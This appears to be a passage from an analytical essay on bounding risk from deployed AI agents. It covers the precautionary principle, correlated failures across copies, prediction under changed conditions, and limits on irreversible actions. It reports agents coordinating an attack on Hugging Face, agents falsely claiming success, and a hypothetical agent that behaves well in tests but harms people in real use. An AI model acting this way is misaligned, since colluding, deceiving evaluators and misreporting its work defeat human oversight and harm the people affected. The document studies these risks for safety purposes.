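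Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this reasoning to public policy. They define ruin as a loss from which nobody can recover, such as the extinction of a species. If a one-off risk of ruin seems reasonable, so will the next one, and the risks accumulate. At 1 in 10,000 per exposure, ruin is 99% likely after about 46,000 exposures. Because the harm of ruin lasts for ever, they treat it as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They conclude that anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of global ruin must first show with near certainty that it is safe. They also argue that past survival is weak evidence of safety, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

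Sunstein made the main objection earlier, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against risk forbids everything. In his view, people find such rules helpful only because they ignore some of the risks. For example, they notice the dangers of a new technology but not the benefits they would lose without it.

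Taleb and colleagues answer that their rule covers only irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Someone who crosses a road carelessly may die, but the mistake does not spread, and other people can learn from it. The rule therefore does not apply to most everyday examples. By the same test, they allow small amounts of nuclear power but would severely restrict genetically modified crops. A reader could accept all their mathematics and still disagree about the crops.

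Their answer doesn't help when either choice could lead to ruin. A powerful AI system might cause a global catastrophe, but it might also stop a pandemic from becoming one. As with CVaR, treating the losses as infinite makes it impossible to rank the options, but comparing the probabilities of ruin still works. The case is therefore stronger without the claim of infinite loss, which is its weakest part.

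Repeated risk doesn't always make ruin almost certain. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. A guarantee against ruin has to limit this total, because the average risk per step can fall towards zero even as ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. After 999 steps, the average risk per step is only 0.65% and still falling, but the chance of having survived them all is 1 in 1,000.

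Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), suggests the more useful test of how much repeated exposure shortens the life expectancy of whatever we want to protect. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a life expectancy of 10,000 years, while the same risk every day gives about 27 years. Taleb also warns against judging any exposure in isolation, because risks from different sources accumulate. Ten companies could each truthfully guarantee a lifetime chance of causing a global catastrophe of no more than 0.5%, but if each chance were 0.5% and the risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 5%.

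### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy fails with probability 0.001 on any given day. On average, one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, at least one copy fails on 63% of days, but the probability that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If the copies instead fail only when a shared trigger occurs, such as a particular date or a message that reaches them all, then all 1,000 fail together with probability 0.001 each day, which gives a 31% chance of this happening at least once in a year.

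The fleet with the common trigger would look safer at first, because it has a 97% chance of going a month without any failure, while the independent fleet has almost no chance of doing so. Even if the trigger causes only a tenth of each copy's failures, there is a 3.6% chance each year that the whole fleet fails at once.

Simultaneous failures matter more when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Taleb and colleagues point out that a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one. Similarly, a hospital could cope for years with one scheduling agent failing each day, but perhaps not with 1,000 failing on the same morning.

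Real agents' failures are far from independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 tasks to two copies of a small Mistral model, with one copy handing its work to the other. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap may have occurred because the second copy received flawed work from the first, but the same pattern appeared when agents worked separately. Replacing one copy with a different company's model reduced the dependence but left most of it, with joint failures on 33.1% of tasks compared with an expected 14.0%.

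Buying from several companies may therefore help less than hoped. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the company once the models already differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Many organisations also have little variety among their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can cause harm in several sectors at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that when an unfamiliar situation misleads every agent built on the same model, their agreement can look like confirmation.

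*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how much dependence researchers find between models varies with the baseline they choose. Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, as separately written programs do. The cause of a joint failure affects which remedy will work, because replacing a model won't help with a situation that is hard for every model. But 1,000 agents that fail together on a hard case do as much damage as 1,000 that fail together because they share a flaw.

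In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack, which goes beyond failing on the same tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that copies of one internal model carried out most of the attack and a second model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

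The agents' communication is much better evidence of dependence than the number of attackers, because 20,000 agents that each had an independent 3.5% chance of attacking would also produce about 700 attackers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and in a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Testing one agent alone could not have measured its chance of joining an attack that other agents had organised. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that its analysis relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but it is hard to see how such errors could mean that the agents acted independently.

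One response is to state the guarantee for the whole fleet and estimate how its failures are related, but this is hard to do accurately. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted a standard statistical model perfectly. The model implied that all three would succeed together 39.2% of the time, but the true figure was 33.0%. Its lower limits should have been correct 95% of the time. They were correct 36% of the time with 250 runs and only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

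The same paper also provides a safer method, which considers every form of dependence consistent with the data and reports the worst case. The resulting guarantee is weak: in one test, four copies all succeeded on 53% of tasks, but the method could guarantee only 41%.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI agents with 23 models and three programming languages to write many versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. Each of the 48 versions that passed an initial screening ran on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when versions voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from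 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting was useful, but much less so than multiplying the failure rates would suggest, since independent failures would have brought the average below one.

Another response, which Taleb and colleagues recommend, is to put barriers between the parts of a system so that a mistake in one part stays local. For example, a company could update the copies of an agent in stages and give each group of copies its own accounts.

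### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an agent's past behaviour implies about its choices when conditions change. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. The observer sees the agent's circumstances, decisions and results, including the utility it gained. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

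In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system then meets patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level 40% of the earlier patients already had. The table gives the proportion of patients who do well according to two possible internal models, both of which fit everything the observer has seen.

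| Treatment | Earlier patients, both models | New patients, model 1 | New patients, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with model 1 would give the new patients treatment B, while a system with model 2 would give them treatment A. No amount of data about the earlier patients can show which model the system has.

Sometimes the observer can still rule out an action. The data show how each treatment works for patients who already had the new blood pressure, but the system might believe anything about how the others would respond. The observer can therefore rule out treatment A only if B would be better even if A helped all the other patients and B helped none of them. Here B would help at least 40% of patients and A at most 80%, so A remains possible. If instead 90% of the earlier patients had already had that blood pressure, and B had helped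 all of them but A only half, then B would help at least 90% and A at most 55%, so the observer could rule out A.

This works only if the observer knows exactly what the change does. Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent learns that something has changed, but nobody specifies how, past behaviour cannot rule out any action. The predictions improve if the observer has watched the agent in several environments, has data about the new one, or knows something about what causes what. Good behaviour under the old conditions is therefore not enough to prove good behaviour under the new ones, though this doesn't mean that the agent will behave badly.

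A tester can allow for moderate changes in how often situations occur. If no kind of situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, and the agent handles each kind as before, then the violation probability rises at most tenfold. A tested limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. This argument fails if a situation that never occurred in testing occurs in use, because any increase from zero is more than tenfold.

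Testing hazards one at a time can miss failures that occur when they are combined. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with four kinds of hazard, including planted instructions and faulty apps. Agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs without hazards and 20.0% of runs with hazards combined. One of the hazards alone produced a higher rate, 25.2%, but 18.9% of the failures in the combined tests occurred in none of the matching single-hazard tests.

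### An agent that is harmful only outside tests

Suppose an agent acts harmfully only in one circumstance, which arises in 2% of real tasks and never in tests. No sample of tests, however large, will contain a failure. After a million clean tests, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 in a million. That limit is correct for the test distribution, but the rate in real use is nearly 7,000 times higher. A higher confidence level would not help, because it only guards against samples that misrepresent the test distribution.

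Clean tests can even slightly raise the probability that an agent is harmful only outside tests. If a tester starts out 90% sure that an agent is safe, with a 5% chance that it fails in 1% of all runs and a 5% chance that it is harmful only outside tests, then 1,000 clean runs practically rule out the 1% failure rate. The tests don't distinguish between the other two possibilities, so the probability that the agent is harmful only outside tests rises from 5% to 5.3%.

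The same arithmetic applies to accidents. A payroll program that fails only on 29 February will pass every test on any other day. A strategic agent is more dangerous because it can choose when to cause harm. If its goal conflicts with its developer's, it has most reason to act when it would succeed, which may also be when the damage is greatest. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent's past behaviour implies nothing about its choices in new conditions if its real objective may have nothing to do with the one the observer measured.

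Making tests resemble real use can expose a harmful agent only if the tests can include the circumstance in which it causes harm. If that circumstance arises in 2% of tasks, 150 tasks drawn at random from real use would have a 95% chance of including it. Replaying real conversations comes fairly close to such a draw, since a model rarely classified the replays as tests. But no harmless test can include the circumstance if the agent is harmful only when its actions have real consequences.

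A company could instead review a random 10% of the agent's real actions before they take effect. On average, nine harmful actions would get through before a reviewer stopped one. That may be acceptable for small overpayments, which the company can recover, but not for irreversible harm. To rule out such an agent in advance, a developer needs evidence other than its test results, such as an understanding of how it works internally or proof that it lacks the means to do the harm.

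### Harms that nobody specified

A guarantee covers only the events in its definition, and only if a person or program can recognise them. An agent could stay within a limit on forwarding confidential files while describing their contents in its own words. It could also give customers bad legal advice, which is outside the definition. Even a harm the definition covers may be far worse than expected, because the guarantee limits only the harm's probability.

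Failures are hard to detect when the evidence comes from the agent itself. In the hazard tests, agents falsely claimed success in 61.4% of runs with combined hazards and 27.4% of runs with no hazards. A monitor that relied on their reports would have counted many failures as successes.

Some harms don't appear in any single run. A lending agent might make thousands of decisions that each look defensible but together leave a neighbourhood without credit. Christiano describes a more extreme case, in which safeguards force every large change to happen in thousands of tiny pieces. An AI system could still do enormous damage if people did not understand the pieces. A low-stakes setting gives people time to correct a problem, but that time only helps if they can recognise the problem.

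Training an agent to stay within a limit may push it towards harms that the limit leaves out. A debt-collection agent trained not to threaten people might start phoning them at three in the morning. Its developer could extend the limit to cover night calls after the first complaints, and do the same for each new problem. This is reasonable when the first instance of each harm is bearable, but it cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to update the limit.

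A broader definition would cover more of these harms in advance. For example, the developer could count any change to a file or account that the task did not require. This would include many harms that nobody had thought of, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would still miss harm that an agent caused by persuading someone to act.

### Absolute limits on irreversible actions

A designer can set an aggregate limit on reversible harms and ban irreversible actions outright. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly divide the constraints in their agent contracts into soft and hard ones. An agent breaks the contract if it violates a hard constraint even once, but it may violate a soft constraint if it recovers within a set number of steps. An office agent might have a soft constraint on the tone of its emails and a hard constraint against deleting the last copy of a backup.

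The most reliable way to enforce such a ban is to deny the agent the ability to break it. This works regardless of the agent's goals or how many copies run. It also requires no probability estimate, whereas a shield relies on one to decide whether an action is safe enough.

These limits are less absolute in practice. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated. The designer also has to know which actions are irreversible, but a series of harmless steps can have an irreversible result. For example, 1,000 agents that each sell a few shares can together cause a crash. The designer therefore has to limit the total amount of permitted actions in addition to banning individual ones.

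The agent also takes up human attention if it has to ask a person before it takes a dangerous step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent needs to ask. At each step in their model, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. It learns only from the mentor's answers, because trying an action to see what happens could be fatal. They assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

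Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with that assumption, an agent must in the worst case either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. If a company's agents made 100,000 runs a day and asked for help in 0.5% of them, they would make 500 requests. At five minutes each, these would take about 42 hours to answer, a full day's work for five or six people.

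The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the period grows longer, the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of steps, and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic idea as acting alone in situations close to ones the agent has already asked about and asking for help in the rest. It is unknown whether a human supervisor's judgement about everything an office agent does is simple enough to learn this way, and the agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes.

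A cautious agent also gives up some learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment of a broad class. Such agents can never stop exploring. The paper proves that, unless the agent reaches a state in which it can expect near-perfect rewards forever, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. An agent that must never take certain actions will therefore sometimes miss the best policy, but that seems a small loss compared with trying everything.

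Absolute limits are hardest to accept when refusing to act is also dangerous. Suppose an agent manages a power grid during an emergency. Cutting off a district could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home, but leaving it connected could let a blackout spread to several hospitals. Sunstein's objection applies fully here, because a ban on irreversible harm would forbid both choices. Absolute limits work best for actions that can wait, such as deleting the last copy of a backup, where waiting a day for a person's approval usually does little harm. When waiting could also kill people, someone still has to compare the probabilities.
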